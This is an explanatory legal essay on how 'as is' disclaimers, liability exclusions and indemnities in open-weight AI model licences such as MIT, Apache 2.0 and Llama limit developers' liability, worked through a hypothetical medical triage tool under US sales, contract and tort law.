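# Warranty disclaimers and "as is" licences as limits on AI developers' liability

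## What does an "as is" clause in a model licence do?

An "as is" clause is a contract or licence term under which the recipient accepts a thing with all its faults. Sellers of used cars and machinery have long relied on such clauses, and programmers who give software away adopted them. Most open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone may download and run, now come with one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public repository, as of January 2026. It counted 223 under the Apache 2.0 licence and 63 under the MIT licence. More than half of the sample therefore uses one of two standard open-source software licences, both of which disclaim every warranty and exclude the developer's liability.

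How much an "as is" clause protects a developer depends on where the developer's duty comes from. A contractual duty comes from a promise, and as a rule only the other party to the contract can enforce it. The parties can leave a promise out of the contract, so a developer that promises nothing about quality has no such promise to break. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the law gives a claim without any contract. A motorist, for example, owes a duty of care to pedestrians with whom she has no contract. Contract terms can sometimes limit tort claims too, but under stricter conditions.

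Suppose a developer (the releaser) publishes a language model for free under Apache 2.0. A software firm (the deployer) uses the model to build a triage tool that sorts patients by urgency, and sells the tool to clinics. The tool wrongly rates one patient's symptoms as harmless, the patient is injured because treatment comes late, and the deployer loses money when clinics demand refunds.

### The promises that sales law supplies

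To sue the releaser in contract, the deployer needs a promise about quality. The usual source is the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute whose Article 2 governs sales of goods in nearly every US state. Whether Article 2 applies to a free download is disputed, but both licences use its terms and are hard to understand without it.

An express warranty arises from what the seller communicates. Under section 2-313 of New York's Uniform Commercial Code, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample*, a statement of fact, a promise, a description or a sample binds the seller once it becomes part of "the basis of the bargain". The seller need not use the word "guarantee" or intend to warrant anything, but under the section's second paragraph, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*, mere opinion or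 praise creates no warranty. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* includes a note on a case in which a seller described a crane as having 30-inch treads and delivered one with 24-inch treads. The court held that the description was a warranty. Advertisements in the same case created no warranty, because nothing showed that the buyer had read them. The same distinctions would apply to a model card, the developer's description of a model. Calling the model "powerful" is praise, whereas a stated test score is an assertion of fact, which creates a warranty only if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain.

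The implied warranty of merchantability applies without any statement by the seller. Under section 2-314, in the New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty*, it is part of every sale by a merchant in goods of that kind, unless the parties exclude it. The goods must pass without objection in the trade under their description and be "fit for the ordinary purposes for which such goods are used". According to the official comments in the D.C. Council's code, someone who makes an isolated sale is not a merchant for this warranty, and in cases of doubt the price is an excellent guide to the quality the seller owes. The buyer must also prove that the breach caused the loss. The ordinary purpose of a general-purpose language model is presumably to read and write text on many subjects. A model that produced gibberish would fail that test, but one that writes competently and gets some medical questions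 wrong probably would not.

Under Section 2-315, a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose arises when the seller has reason to know the buyer's particular purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's skill to choose suitable goods. The Hawaii State Legislature's comments on the section use the example of shoes: people ordinarily walk in them on level ground, but a seller may know that a customer wants a pair for climbing mountains. A deployer that uses a model for triage likewise has a particular purpose, but a releaser that posts the weights publicly does not know about it, so this warranty would hardly ever arise unless the two had corresponded about the project.

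### How a seller removes them

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-316* gives a seller more than one way to exclude the implied warranties. In the formal method, a disclaimer of the warranty of merchantability must mention "merchantability" and, if written, must be conspicuous. A disclaimer of fitness for a particular purpose must be both written and conspicuous, but it can use general language.

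"Conspicuous" means that the text calls attention to itself. Lawyers have long used capital letters for this purpose. In *The MIT License, Line by Line*, a lawyer's commentary, Mitchell (2016) calls the belief that capitals alone are enough a delusion, and notes that courts have criticised the habit. Open-source licences still use capitals partly because a plain-text file offers few other ways to make a paragraph stand out.

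Expressions such as "as is" or "with all faults" exclude all implied warranties, even without the word "merchantability", "unless the circumstances indicate otherwise". According to the Hawaii State Legislature's comments on section 2-316, such phrases in ordinary commercial usage mean that the buyer "takes the entire risk as to the quality of the ...". The exception for circumstances is vague. *Sales and Leases*, a study outline, gives the example of a trade in which sellers customarily repair defective goods despite the phrase, and suggests that a seller's fraud may also fall under the exception.

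A buyer who examines the goods before contracting also loses any implied warranty against defects that the examination ought to have revealed. Under the comments, a professional buyer is expected to notice what a professional would notice. A deployer that tested the model on medical questions before building on it would therefore struggle to complain of errors that those tests should have exposed. The examination does not remove the implied warranty against hidden defects. A deployer that could have run tests but did not has refused to examine the model only if the seller first demanded an examination.

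Express warranties are much harder to disclaim. Under section 2-316, courts must read the promise and the disclaimer as consistent where they reasonably can; otherwise, the promise prevails. The official comments on section 2-313 explain that warranty law exists to determine what the seller agreed to sell, so a general clause disclaiming "all warranties, express or implied" cannot reduce what the seller described. Few buyers would knowingly pay a real price for an empty obligation. If the releaser said it had trained the model on a named collection of medical records, and it had not, the words "as is" would not defeat the deployer's complaint, assuming that Article 2 applied. However, the comment's reasoning assumes that the buyer paid a price, and the releaser charged none.

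### Limits on remedies, and who else may sue

A seller may instead keep the warranty but limit what the buyer can recover if it is breached. Section 2-719, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Contractual modification or limitation of remedy*, allows the parties to replace damages with, for example, repair or a refund. If that substitute fails of its essential purpose, the ordinary remedies become available again. The parties may also exclude consequential damages, unless the exclusion is unconscionable, or grossly unfair. Consequential damages cover losses that follow from the defect, such as lost business or bodily injury, rather than the reduced value of the goods themselves.

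Under the section, an exclusion of damages for personal injury from consumer goods is "prima facie unconscionable", meaning that a court presumes it unfair unless the seller shows otherwise. The presumption does not apply to exclusions of damages for commercial loss. In one Hawaii case, a pacemaker manufacturer failed to rebut the presumption. The deployer's lost revenue is plainly a commercial loss. The patient's injury is the kind of harm the presumption covers, although a tool sold to clinics does not fit easily within the category of "consumer goods".

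The presumption offers less protection than it seems to, because it concerns remedies for a broken warranty. Under the official comment, the seller "in all cases" remains free to disclaim the warranty itself. A releaser that validly disclaims the warranty does not have to defend a limit on damages for breaching it.

The patient faces a further obstacle, having bought nothing from the releaser. Traditionally only a party to the contract could sue on its warranties, a requirement known as privity. Section 2-318 relaxes it, and the UCC offers the states three versions:

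- Alternative A, in force in the District of Columbia, extends the warranty to the buyer's family, household and house guests who suffer bodily injury. The comments in the D.C. Council's code leave wider extensions to the courts.
- Alternative B covers any natural person whom the seller could reasonably expect the goods to affect and who suffers bodily injury. New York's rule, in FindLaw's *Third Party Beneficiaries of Warranties Express or Implied*, follows this pattern.
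- Alternative C drops both the word "natural" and the requirement of bodily injury, so that a company may claim too. The Iowa Legislature's *Third party beneficiaries of warranties express or implied* (2011) has this wording.

Texas adopted none of these alternatives and leaves the matter to its courts (Public.Law, *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 2.318*). The triage patient falls outside the text of Alternative A and plausibly within B and C. But a beneficiary receives only the warranty that the buyer received. Each alternative limits the seller's ability to exclude beneficiaries, yet the official comment explains that a disclaimer valid against the buyer is "equally operative against beneficiaries". The same comment leaves negligence claims untouched.

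### The MIT and Apache wording

Under the UCC rules, the sentences of a licence can be sorted by what they do. A warranty disclaimer removes the promise. A limitation of liability leaves the duty in place but caps or excludes the damages for breaching it. An exculpatory clause is an advance agreement not to hold someone liable for harm, including harm from negligence, so it also covers duties that no contract created. Drafters tend to run these together, which matters because different rules govern each.

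The Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* covers warranties and liability in two sentences. The first disclaims warranties by providing the software "as is", which triggers the shortcut in section 2-316, and "without warranty of any kind, express or implied". It also names merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose, in capitals, so it follows the formal method too. The last warranty it disclaims is noninfringement, the promise that the software does not violate anyone else's intellectual property. The words "express or implied" have the least effect, given how section 2-316 treats express promises.

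The next sentence of the MIT licence excludes the authors' and copyright holders' liability for "any claim, damages or other liability". Mitchell reads this as a cap of zero; commercial software licences often set the cap at a multiple of the past year's fees. The exclusion applies "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". Without the word "tort", courts sometimes confine such language to contract claims. Including it makes the sentence an exculpatory clause as well as a limitation of liability, though it never mentions negligence by name. The exclusion also covers anything that arises from the software or its use. Mitchell warns that courts construe such clauses strictly against the party they protect, so a court may apply the exclusion more narrowly than its wording suggests.

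The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) deals with warranties and liability in three sections. Section 7 begins with a disclaimer much like MIT's, but also covers title (the promise that the licensor has the right to license the work) and "conditions", a word that English and Commonwealth sales law uses for the more important terms of a contract. Its final sentence, which has no counterpart in the MIT licence, makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work" and requires them to "assume any risks" of exercising the licence. The user therefore takes on the decision about whether the work is suitable, as well as any loss. A deployer who wants to use a general language model for triage must judge whether it is good enough, and the releaser would quote the sentence against any suggestion that it had vouched for medical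 use.

Section 8 limits liability "in tort (including negligence), contract, or otherwise", so it expressly covers negligence, which the MIT licence covers only by implication. It excludes direct, indirect and consequential damages, even if the contributor had been warned that they might occur. Its examples are lost goodwill, work stoppage, computer failure and other commercial losses. It does not mention bodily injury, although its general words are wide enough to include it. More important for the patient, the section excludes only liability "to You", meaning a person or entity exercising permissions under the licence. This definition covers the deployer but not a patient whom a clinic assessed with the finished tool. Whether either licence's reference to tort is effective depends on tort law and on who is suing.

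Both Apache sections also make exceptions for written agreements and applicable law, and section 8 gives "deliberate and grossly negligent acts" as an example of what the law may require. Gross negligence is carelessness far beyond an ordinary lapse. The phrase is most naturally read as illustrating the exception, not enlarging it, so if a state allowed parties to exclude liability for gross negligence, the Apache licence would not restore that liability. The MIT licence has no such language, but a mandatory rule overrides a licence whether or not the drafter acknowledged it. Apache's wording may still help the releaser, because a court has less reason to strike down a clause as excessive if it already gives way to mandatory law.

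Section 9 lets the deployer sell its clinics support or a warranty, such as a guarantee of the tool's accuracy, but only on its own behalf. The deployer must also indemnify the contributors (cover their losses) if that added promise leads to claims against them.

### What developers copy and what they change

Some developers use a standard software licence without adapting it to models. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0, and Google's developer site reproduces the 2004 licence unchanged. The licence does not specifically address weights or generated text. It defines the licensed "Work" as a work of authorship, and Chae and colleagues doubt that weights qualify for copyright, which requires a human author. A court would probably still treat the weights as the licensed work because the developer offered them under the licence, even though the definition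 does not clearly cover them.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has moved away from the standard wording. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, as posted on Hugging Face, kept MIT's disclaimer intact and added only a duty on large commercial users to display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The July 2026 licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* defines "Software" to include weights and parameters, and disclaims warranties for the software "and any output and results therefrom". The liability sentence does not mention output and still refers only to the software and to use of or dealings in it.

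The reference to output is older than Kimi K3. Meta (2023) included it in the Llama 2 licence, and Meta's page for Llama 3.2 repeats it. Meta departs further from the open-source forms on liability. Its Llama 3.1 licence names both negligence and products liability but excludes only lost profits and indirect, consequential and similar damages. The Apache licence also excludes direct damages, so Meta's exclusion is narrower on this point.

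Chae and colleagues propose a similar update to the Apache licence. Their redraft replaces "Work" with "Model" and extends sections 7 and 8 to the model's "Outputs". This would change little for the triage firm under section 8, which already covers damages from using the work, since the bad advice came from using it. The extension more clearly helps the releaser under section 7, where the deployer could otherwise argue that "as is" described the file of weights and not the advice. A new sentence in that section may matter more than either extension. In it, the user acknowledges that the model is "a statistical tool" that may generate factually incorrect content. A deployer that had accepted those words would struggle to argue that it relied on the releaser for correct medical answers.

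## Does a free model carry any warranty, and who bears a business's losses?

Implied warranties come from sales law, and a free download may not be a sale. To rely on the implied warranty of merchantability, the triage firm must show that the weights are goods, that the releaser is a merchant, and that the firm bought the weights, which is the hardest of the three to show.

### Is a download a sale of goods?

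The UCC defines goods as things that are movable when the parties identify them to the contract. A robot with a model inside it easily qualifies, but a file of weights on a server may not. Courts faced the same difficulty with ordinary software. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as goods and compared a program on a disk to music on a compact disc, but the analogy is weaker when there is no disk. *Software Contracting* (O'Rourke, 2007), a discussion draft for the American Law Institute (ALI), a law-reform body, still listed the classification of software as an open problem. It quotes a federal judge's remark that software licences "exist in a legislative void".

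Fortnow and Kim, in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*, conclude that standalone AI software falls outside Article 2's definition of goods as written. They expect classification to become harder, and one of their hard cases is software that helps a doctor with a diagnosis. Where a transaction mixes goods and services, most courts ask which predominated. Courts also sometimes apply Article 2 by analogy to transactions it does not cover, such as leases, and one court that did so rejected "the tyranny of labels". Fortnow and Kim want courts to extend Article 2 to AI in the same way, because requiring goods to be tangible would shield developers from liability.

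A court that accepted this would still have to find a sale, which section 2-106 defines as the passing of title from seller to buyer for a price. A releaser using Apache 2.0 keeps whatever copyright it has and grants permission to use the work, so at most the firm gets title to its own copy. The firm also pays no money. Section 2-304 allows a price in another form, and the firm could argue that it paid by keeping the releaser's notices in its product, which spreads the releaser's name. That is a very strained reading of "price". Someone who downloads the model and only runs it privately owes no notices, yet receives the same file on the same terms. The analogy with leases does not help much, since people who lease equipment pay for it.

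Whether the releaser is a merchant matters less, because even a merchant makes no sale by giving a model away. If models are goods, a company that regularly publishes models and sells access to other models deals in goods of that kind, while a student who uploads one modified model probably does not.

Most likely, then, no implied warranty arises, and the disclaimer confirms what the law already provides. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, describes a similar common intuition that a free thing comes "as is" and that the clause notifies anyone who did not infer this from the lack of a price. The releaser still has reasons to include the clause, since a court might apply Article 2 by analogy, and the exclusion of liability also covers claims that do not depend on a warranty.

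If a court did find a warranty of merchantability, it would have to decide what a general-purpose model is ordinarily for. Every current model would breach the warranty if that purpose were to give true answers, but almost none would if it were only to produce fluent text. Merchantability depends on what the trade accepts, which suggests comparing the model with others of its kind at the time of release. On that test, occasional falsehoods are no breach, but corrupted weights, or an error rate far above that of similar models, might be. Fortnow and Kim contrast ChatGPT with Google Sheets. Both come "as is", but the spreadsheet rarely miscalculates, while OpenAI's terms acknowledge that ChatGPT produces inaccurate output. Fortnow and Kim see this difference as a reason for stricter liability. Under existing warranty law, however, the acknowledgement probably helps the developer, because it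 lowers what a buyer can reasonably expect.

### Is the licence a contract?

A licence can be a contract without being a sale. This matters to a developer releasing a free model, which wants the exclusion of liability to bind the business using it but does not want to owe that business a seller's warranties.

A contract needs consideration, something that each side gives in exchange for what it receives. *Rethinking Consideration in the Electronic Age* (Hillman and O'Rourke, 2010) gives the example of a rich man who promises a homeless person clothes if that person walks to a shop. The walk is consideration if the man wants it in return for his promise, perhaps because he owns a restaurant and wants the person away from its door. If he is merely being generous, the walk is just how the person collects a gift. Courts judge his motive as a reasonable observer would, and getting something in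 return need only be one of his reasons.

On this basis, Hillman and O'Rourke argue that licences with "copyleft" terms are contracts. These terms require anyone who passes on modified software to disclose its source code and keep the same licence, which is more than a gift requires. The MIT and Apache licences have no copyleft terms. Both require the firm to pass on certain notices, and Apache also requires it to mark the files it has changed.

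The Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) suggests that even duties of this kind have value. Jacobsen managed a free program for model railways, and a commercial competitor allegedly copied some of its files without the attribution and change notices the licence required. The trial court saw at most a breach of contract and refused a preliminary injunction. The appeal court vacated that decision and treated the terms as conditions of the copyright permission. It added that there can be "economic consideration" without payment, because a free release can bring its author market share, reputation and improvements from strangers. However, the dispute was about copyright infringement, so the court did not have to decide whether the author had validly excluded a warranty or a negligence claim.

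Hillman and O'Rourke note that some supporters of the contract view also find consideration in the licensee's waiver of warranty claims. If no warranty existed, the licensee gives up nothing by waiving it, but its waiver of negligence claims is worth something to the developer who released the model.

The firm must also have agreed to the terms, which for an open-weight model are usually in a text file beside the weights. In *Jacobsen*, the downloaded files referred to a file named COPYING, which the court thought set out the terms clearly. Hillman (2010), in *Contract Law in Context*, adds that open-source licences often define copying or modifying the software as acceptance. The triage firm would find it awkward to deny agreeing, since the licence is its only permission to copy and resell the model. The Apache licence also requires the firm to give its text to anyone who receives a copy.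 The argument about permission is weaker if Chae and colleagues are right to doubt that copyright protects weights, because the firm would then have needed no permission.

Fortnow and Kim would go further and enforce only the parts of an AI product's standard terms that grant and define the right to use it, which would make the disclaimers unenforceable. They reason that consumers do not read online terms and cannot bargain over them, but this applies less to a company that builds a medical product. Under present law, a court would probably hold the firm to the licence. If the court instead found that the licence was a bare permission and not a contract, the firm would still have no implied warranty, but the releaser would have a weaker basis for excluding liability for negligence.

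### What can survive "as is"

The firm's best contractual argument is that the model card misstated a fact. According to Fortnow and Kim, a company's public statements and advertisements may create an express warranty, and the buyer need not prove any particular reliance on them. A releaser that reports a score of 85 per cent on a medical examination asserts that it ran the test and got that result, but does not promise that the model can triage patients. If the examination questions were in the training data, the score could be accurate and still mislead, and the complaint would look more like misrepresentation than breach of warranty. The firm would have a much stronger case if the card described the model as "validated for emergency triage".

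Commercial suppliers often protect themselves with a merger clause, which declares the written agreement complete. Fortnow and Kim cite decisions in which courts dismissed express-warranty claims because such a clause excluded statements made outside the agreement. The OpenAI terms they examined in 2023 combined a merger clause with a disclaimer. The MIT and Apache licences have no merger clause, so a developer who releases a model under either one would struggle to argue that a model card in the same repository is not part of the agreement. The developer's better argument would be that the model was free, which makes it doubtful that there was any bargain.

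Fraud does not require a sale. The firm would have to show that the releaser made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, and that the firm relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Courts generally refuse to let a party disclaim its own fraud, although Fortnow and Kim point to research on cases in which plaintiffs lost because they had signed a disclaimer they should have read.

What if the releaser lied about nothing but kept quiet about a serious fault? The ALI addressed this in its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, which its members approved unanimously in May 2009. Section 3.05(b) contains a warranty that the software has no material hidden defects known to the supplier at the time of transfer. An "as is" clause cannot remove it. The drafters, Hillman and O'Rourke (2009), in *ALI Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, explain its limits:

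- The supplier must actually know of the defect. Carelessness in not knowing is not enough.
- The defect must be one that would not surface in tests the customer ran or should have run.
- It must be serious enough that the customer does not get substantially what it bargained for.
- A supplier that discloses the defect is not liable for it under this warranty.

Software companies objected that the rule was new law and would lead to more litigation. The drafters replied that it restated existing duties to disclose and the tort of fraudulent concealment. For an AI model, the case would often depend on whether the defect was hidden. A triage firm that tests the model on medical cases should find a general weakness in medical reasoning, but it might not find a rare trigger phrase that switches the model into harmful behaviour.

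The warranty binds only a supplier that receives money or a right to payment, so it does not apply to a free release. The drafters deliberately limited only this provision, since their overview in Communications of the ACM, *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, treats most open-source licences as contracts within the project's scope. In CIO's *New software contract principles prompt worries*, the software-testing expert Cem Kaner thought the final text went to "great lengths to exclude open-source software". Where a commercial product contains open-source parts, he expected judges to decide case by case how far the warranties extend.

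That leaves the triage firm exposed, because it charges for its tool. If it knew that the model regularly missed signs of sepsis and sold the tool without telling the clinics, it could owe them this warranty even though it received none from the releaser. The *Principles* are a proposal, however, and bind nobody until a court adopts them.

### The economic loss rule and the firm's $2 million

Because contract law offers the firm so little, it might sue in negligence, alleging that the releaser trained or tested the model carelessly. It would then face the economic loss rule, under which purely financial loss between contracting parties is usually a matter for contract. Businesses can divide financial risk through prices, warranties and insurance, and a tort claim would let one of them recover a loss it had agreed to bear. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), ship operators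 sought repair costs and lost income after defective turbines damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court rejected the tort claims and left the operators to seek a remedy under warranty law.

Courts have treated software in much the same way since the mid-1990s. Choi finds that they defer mainly to contract, particularly where nobody is physically injured, which leaves software customers with little or no remedy. He also cites work on exceptions, including decisions that allowed tort claims for financial loss after data breaches. The firm could argue that the rule depends on a contract and that a free licence is not one. This argument would probably help little, because courts are also reluctant to make strangers liable for each other's purely financial losses.

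Suppose that the firm spends $1.5 million on refunds to clinics and $500,000 on repairing the tool. Its claims against the releaser for this $2 million would probably go as follows:

| Claim | Main obstacle | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Implied warranty | No sale, and a valid disclaimer if there was one | Nothing |
| Express warranty from the model card | No price, and the licence excludes damages | Nothing |
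| Negligence | Economic loss rule, and the licence excludes negligence | Nothing |
| Fraud | Proof that the releaser knew the statement was false or did not care | Up to $2 million |

The express warranty is worth so little mainly because the licence excludes damages. Even if the firm proved the model card false, section 8 of the Apache licence would still be an obstacle to its claim for refunds and repairs. A court unwilling to leave a broken promise without a remedy might award the difference in value between the model as described and the model as delivered, but that sum would not include the refunds.

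The clauses are strongest between businesses because these obstacles reinforce one another. A company that has lost only money cannot rely on the UCC's presumption about personal injury, and the economic loss rule stops it from suing in tort instead. A court will also expect a company to read a licence and test a component before selling a product that depends on it.

The firm has more control over its contracts with the clinics. It charges them for a tool whose ordinary purpose is triage, so wrong advice could easily breach a warranty that the releaser never gave. The firm can disclaim that warranty or cap its liability if the clinics agree. If it promises accuracy without a matching promise from the releaser, it bears the losses from the model's errors itself.

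### Who pays when a licence contains an indemnity?

An indemnity goes further than a limitation of liability, because it can oblige the firm to cover the releaser's losses as well as its own. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires the licensee to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising out of or related to the licensee's use or distribution of the model. The MIT licence has no indemnity, and the one in section 9 of the Apache licence covers only claims that result from promises the firm itself adds. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, warns that developers increasingly write their own open-weight licences, with obligations well beyond preserving notices.

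Suppose the patient wins $3 million and the court assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the firm and 30 per cent to the releaser. The firm's share is $2.1 million and the releaser's is $900,000. In the table, both can pay unless otherwise noted.

| Situation | Firm finally pays | Releaser finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity; each pays its own share | $2.1 million | $900,000 |
| Llama-style indemnity that covers the releaser's own fault | $3 million | $0 |
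| Same indemnity, but the firm is insolvent after paying its own share | $2.1 million | $900,000 |

These figures could change for two reasons. Courts often require clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence, and Meta's indemnity does not mention negligence. A court that read it narrowly might leave Meta to bear its $900,000 itself. The indemnity also does not reduce the patient's rights, so its value to Meta depends on the firm's solvency and insurance.

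The other complication arises under the MIT and Apache licences. Some states let an injured person collect the whole award from either defendant, who may then recover the other's share from it, a right known as contribution. If the patient collected $3 million from the firm, the firm would ask the releaser for its $900,000 share. The releaser could reply that the licence excludes its liability to the firm for any damages from using the model. If a court agreed, the firm would bear the full $3 million even though it never promised to indemnify the releaser. MIT's exclusion of "any claim, damages or other liability" supports this argument better than Apache's, which refers only to damages. A court might still decide that such general wording does not override a right of contribution.

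### What changes when the business pays

Paying for a model does not by itself secure better terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the standard terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI in October 2023. All five supplied their services "as is" and excluded most types of damages. Anthropic's terms also required business customers to indemnify it against essentially any claim related to their access, even if they had broken none of its rules. Fortnow and Kim record that OpenAI capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the fees for the preceding twelve months. Under that cap, a triage firm that had paid $60,000 in that year could have recovered at most 3 per cent of its $2 million loss.

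Many providers now indemnify customers against infringement claims over a model's output, according to Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Versus Proprietary AI Models*, published in July 2025. They do so on conditions, such as the customer leaving content filters on or including set instructions that tell the model to avoid copying. Models released under the MIT or Apache licences come with no such protection. But an infringement indemnity would not help the triage firm, whose losses come from bad medical advice.

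The firm would have to negotiate for protection, perhaps a warranty that the model meets an agreed error rate on a set of triage cases and an indemnity for patients' claims up to a stated sum. It could do this and still use the open-weight model. Cooley notes that companies that host such models for a fee may offer contractual protection, whereas businesses that run a model on their own servers may have no provider indemnity for inaccurate or harmful output. The Future of Life Institute doubts that smaller customers have the bargaining power to change a developer's terms. A customer with that power should get the warranty in writing, because a hosted service looks even less like goods than a downloaded file does, and a court may well refuse to imply a warranty.

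## Can the clause stop an injured person from suing?

The triage patient's position differs from the firm's because she has suffered bodily harm and has no contract with the releaser. Whether tort law gives her a good claim against a releaser that gave its model away is a separate question. For now, we assume that it does and that the releaser's only defence is the licence.

### People who never accepted the licence

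That defence fails against the patient, who never agreed to the licence and probably does not know that the clinic's tool contains the model. The US Supreme Court stated the principle in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002): "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty." An employee had agreed to arbitrate any dispute with his employer, but the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had not, so it could still sue the employer and seek damages for him.

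Broader drafting would not help the releaser. MIT's exclusion, unlike Apache's, is not limited to liability to licensees, but a releaser and a deployer cannot sign away the rights of other people, including bystanders. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), a federal judge let a suit proceed over ChatGPT's alleged role in a man's killing of his mother and then himself. The judge ruled only on the overlap with state proceedings, but terms the son accepted as a user should not defeat a claim for his mother's death.

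The releaser may still use its documents as evidence. If the model card warned against medical use, the releaser could argue that it took reasonable care and that the firm was to blame for ignoring the warning. The patient could respond with her own evidence. An enforceable exculpatory clause, by contrast, would end her negligence claim even if she proved that the releaser had been careless.

### Product liability claims by people who accepted it

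Suppose a man downloads the same model, runs it on his own computer and describes his chest pain to it. He follows its advice to rest, and the delay in treatment makes his heart attack worse. He used the model under the Apache licence, so he probably did agree to its terms.

American courts first faced this question in cases about cars. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a man bought a new Plymouth, and his wife was driving it ten days after delivery when the steering failed. Fine print on the back of the purchase contract disclaimed all warranties except a promise to replace defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles. The major American carmakers all used the same form, so buyers could not get better terms elsewhere. New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce the disclaimer because it was contrary to public policy. The court also let the wife sue, although she had signed nothing.

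*Henningsen* was a warranty case, but California had moved product liability into tort by the time its Supreme Court decided *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), in which a new car's brakes failed and the buyer and his sister were hurt. The dealer had limited its contractual liability to replacing parts. Justice Roger Traynor held that this limit did not matter, because the dealer's strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) came from being in the business of selling cars, not from anything it had promised. On this reasoning, the injured buyer does not have to show that the clause was unfair, because even a clause that is valid in contract has no effect on his tort claim.

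The ALI adopted the rule in section 18 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the case law that courts often follow. Under section 18, disclaimers, waivers and similar terms neither bar nor reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim against a commercial seller or distributor of a new product for harm to persons. The rule has several limits:

- It preserves a claim but does not create one. The injured man must still show that the model is a product, that it was defective and that the releaser counts as a distributor.
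- It covers new products. Dealers in used goods may have more freedom to sell "as is", but this probably matters little for software, since a copy made today is identical to the first.
- It covers harm to persons. If the model's bad advice had only damaged the man's computer, section 18 would not help him.
- An official comment leaves open whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining power could trade away some of their rights for something in return. Nobody bargains over a licence file, so a releaser would struggle to use this opening.

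A buyer who is hurt can therefore sue in tort even where the UCC has let the seller disclaim every implied warranty.

### Negligence claims by people who accepted it

The clause is more likely to defeat a negligence claim. In *Westlye v. Look Sports* (1993), a skier had signed a rental form accepting his equipment "as is" and releasing the shop from liability. He was hurt when a binding did not release. A California appeal court allowed his strict product liability claim but held that the form barred his negligence claim against the shop. The man with the heart attack could likewise be allowed to sue in strict product liability but not in negligence.

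Courts begin with the wording. In *Gross v. Sweet* (1979), a parachute student had signed a form waiving "any and all claims" for personal injury. New York's highest court held that the waiver did not cover the school's negligence because its language did not make that intention unmistakable. The MIT licence has a similar weakness, since it refers to tort without mentioning negligence. The Apache licence mentions negligence, but its examples of excluded damages are all commercial, so an injured user could argue that it does not cover personal injury.

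Texas is stricter. Under *Dresser Industries v. Page Petroleum* (1993), a clause releasing a party from liability for its own negligence must state that intention specifically and be conspicuous, unless the other side actually knew of it. A Texas court could therefore fault the MIT clause for its wording and Apache's section 8 for being in ordinary type.

A clearly worded release is still invalid if it harms the public interest. In the leading case, *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital required patients to give up negligence claims before it would admit them. California's Supreme Court held the release invalid and listed six factors that show a transaction affects the public interest, though not all of them need to be present. The table applies them to the man who ran the model at home and, for comparison, to someone using a hosted chatbot.

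| *Tunkl* factor | Free weights run at home | Hosted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Business suited to public regulation | Arguable, more so for medical advice | Arguable, more so for medical advice |
| Important service, often a necessity | Weak, as substitutes exist | Weak, but stronger for people who depend on it |
| Offered to any member of the public | Yes | Yes |
| Provider has a decisive bargaining advantage | Partly: fixed terms, but many rival models | Largely |
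| Standard terms, with no option to pay for protection | Usually | Usually |
| User is under the provider's control | No | Partly: the provider runs and can change the system |

California courts have generally upheld releases for gyms, diving lessons and other recreation, where the service is not a necessity. A free general-purpose model looks more like these services than like a hospital, so the man would probably lose on this point. The triage patient would not, because if the clinic tried to close the gap in the developer's protection by asking her to sign a release, it would be doing what the hospital did in *Tunkl*.

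Some states are stricter than California. Virginia's Supreme Court held in *Hiett v. Lake Barcroft* (1992) that people cannot waive in advance another party's liability for negligently causing personal injury, and Louisiana's civil code voids clauses that exclude liability for physical injury. A developer whose model people download everywhere therefore cannot count on California's approach.

### Gross negligence, minors and intentional harm

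Even where a release covers ordinary carelessness, it usually does not cover gross negligence. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a 14-year-old girl with disabilities drowned at a city summer camp after her mother had signed a release. California's Supreme Court refused to apply the release to gross negligence, without weighing the *Tunkl* factors. A developer might be grossly negligent if its own tests showed that a model gave dangerous medical advice and it published the model without disclosing the results. Failing to run one more benchmark would be unlikely to qualify.

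The girl's age also matters, because a minor can usually cancel a contract. Section 6710 of California's Family Code extends that right to the heirs or personal representative of a minor who dies. The right has limits. In 2012 a federal court in Illinois held minors to the choice of court in Facebook's terms because they had kept using the site. Courts disagree about releases that parents sign for their children. New Jersey's highest court refused in 2006 to enforce one that protected a commercial skate park, while California courts have upheld parents' releases of claims for ordinary negligence.

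Intentional harm is the clearest case. Section 1668 of the California Civil Code forbids contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for fraud, "willful injury to the person or property of another", or violations of law. California's Supreme Court has considered whether it also forbids clauses that only cap damages. In that case, a food company alleged that its manufacturer had secretly offered to copy its barbecue sauce and sell the copy to the company's main customer. The company sought $6 million in lost profits and punitive damages, but the contract excluded lost profits. The trial court thought section 1668 applied only to complete exemptions.

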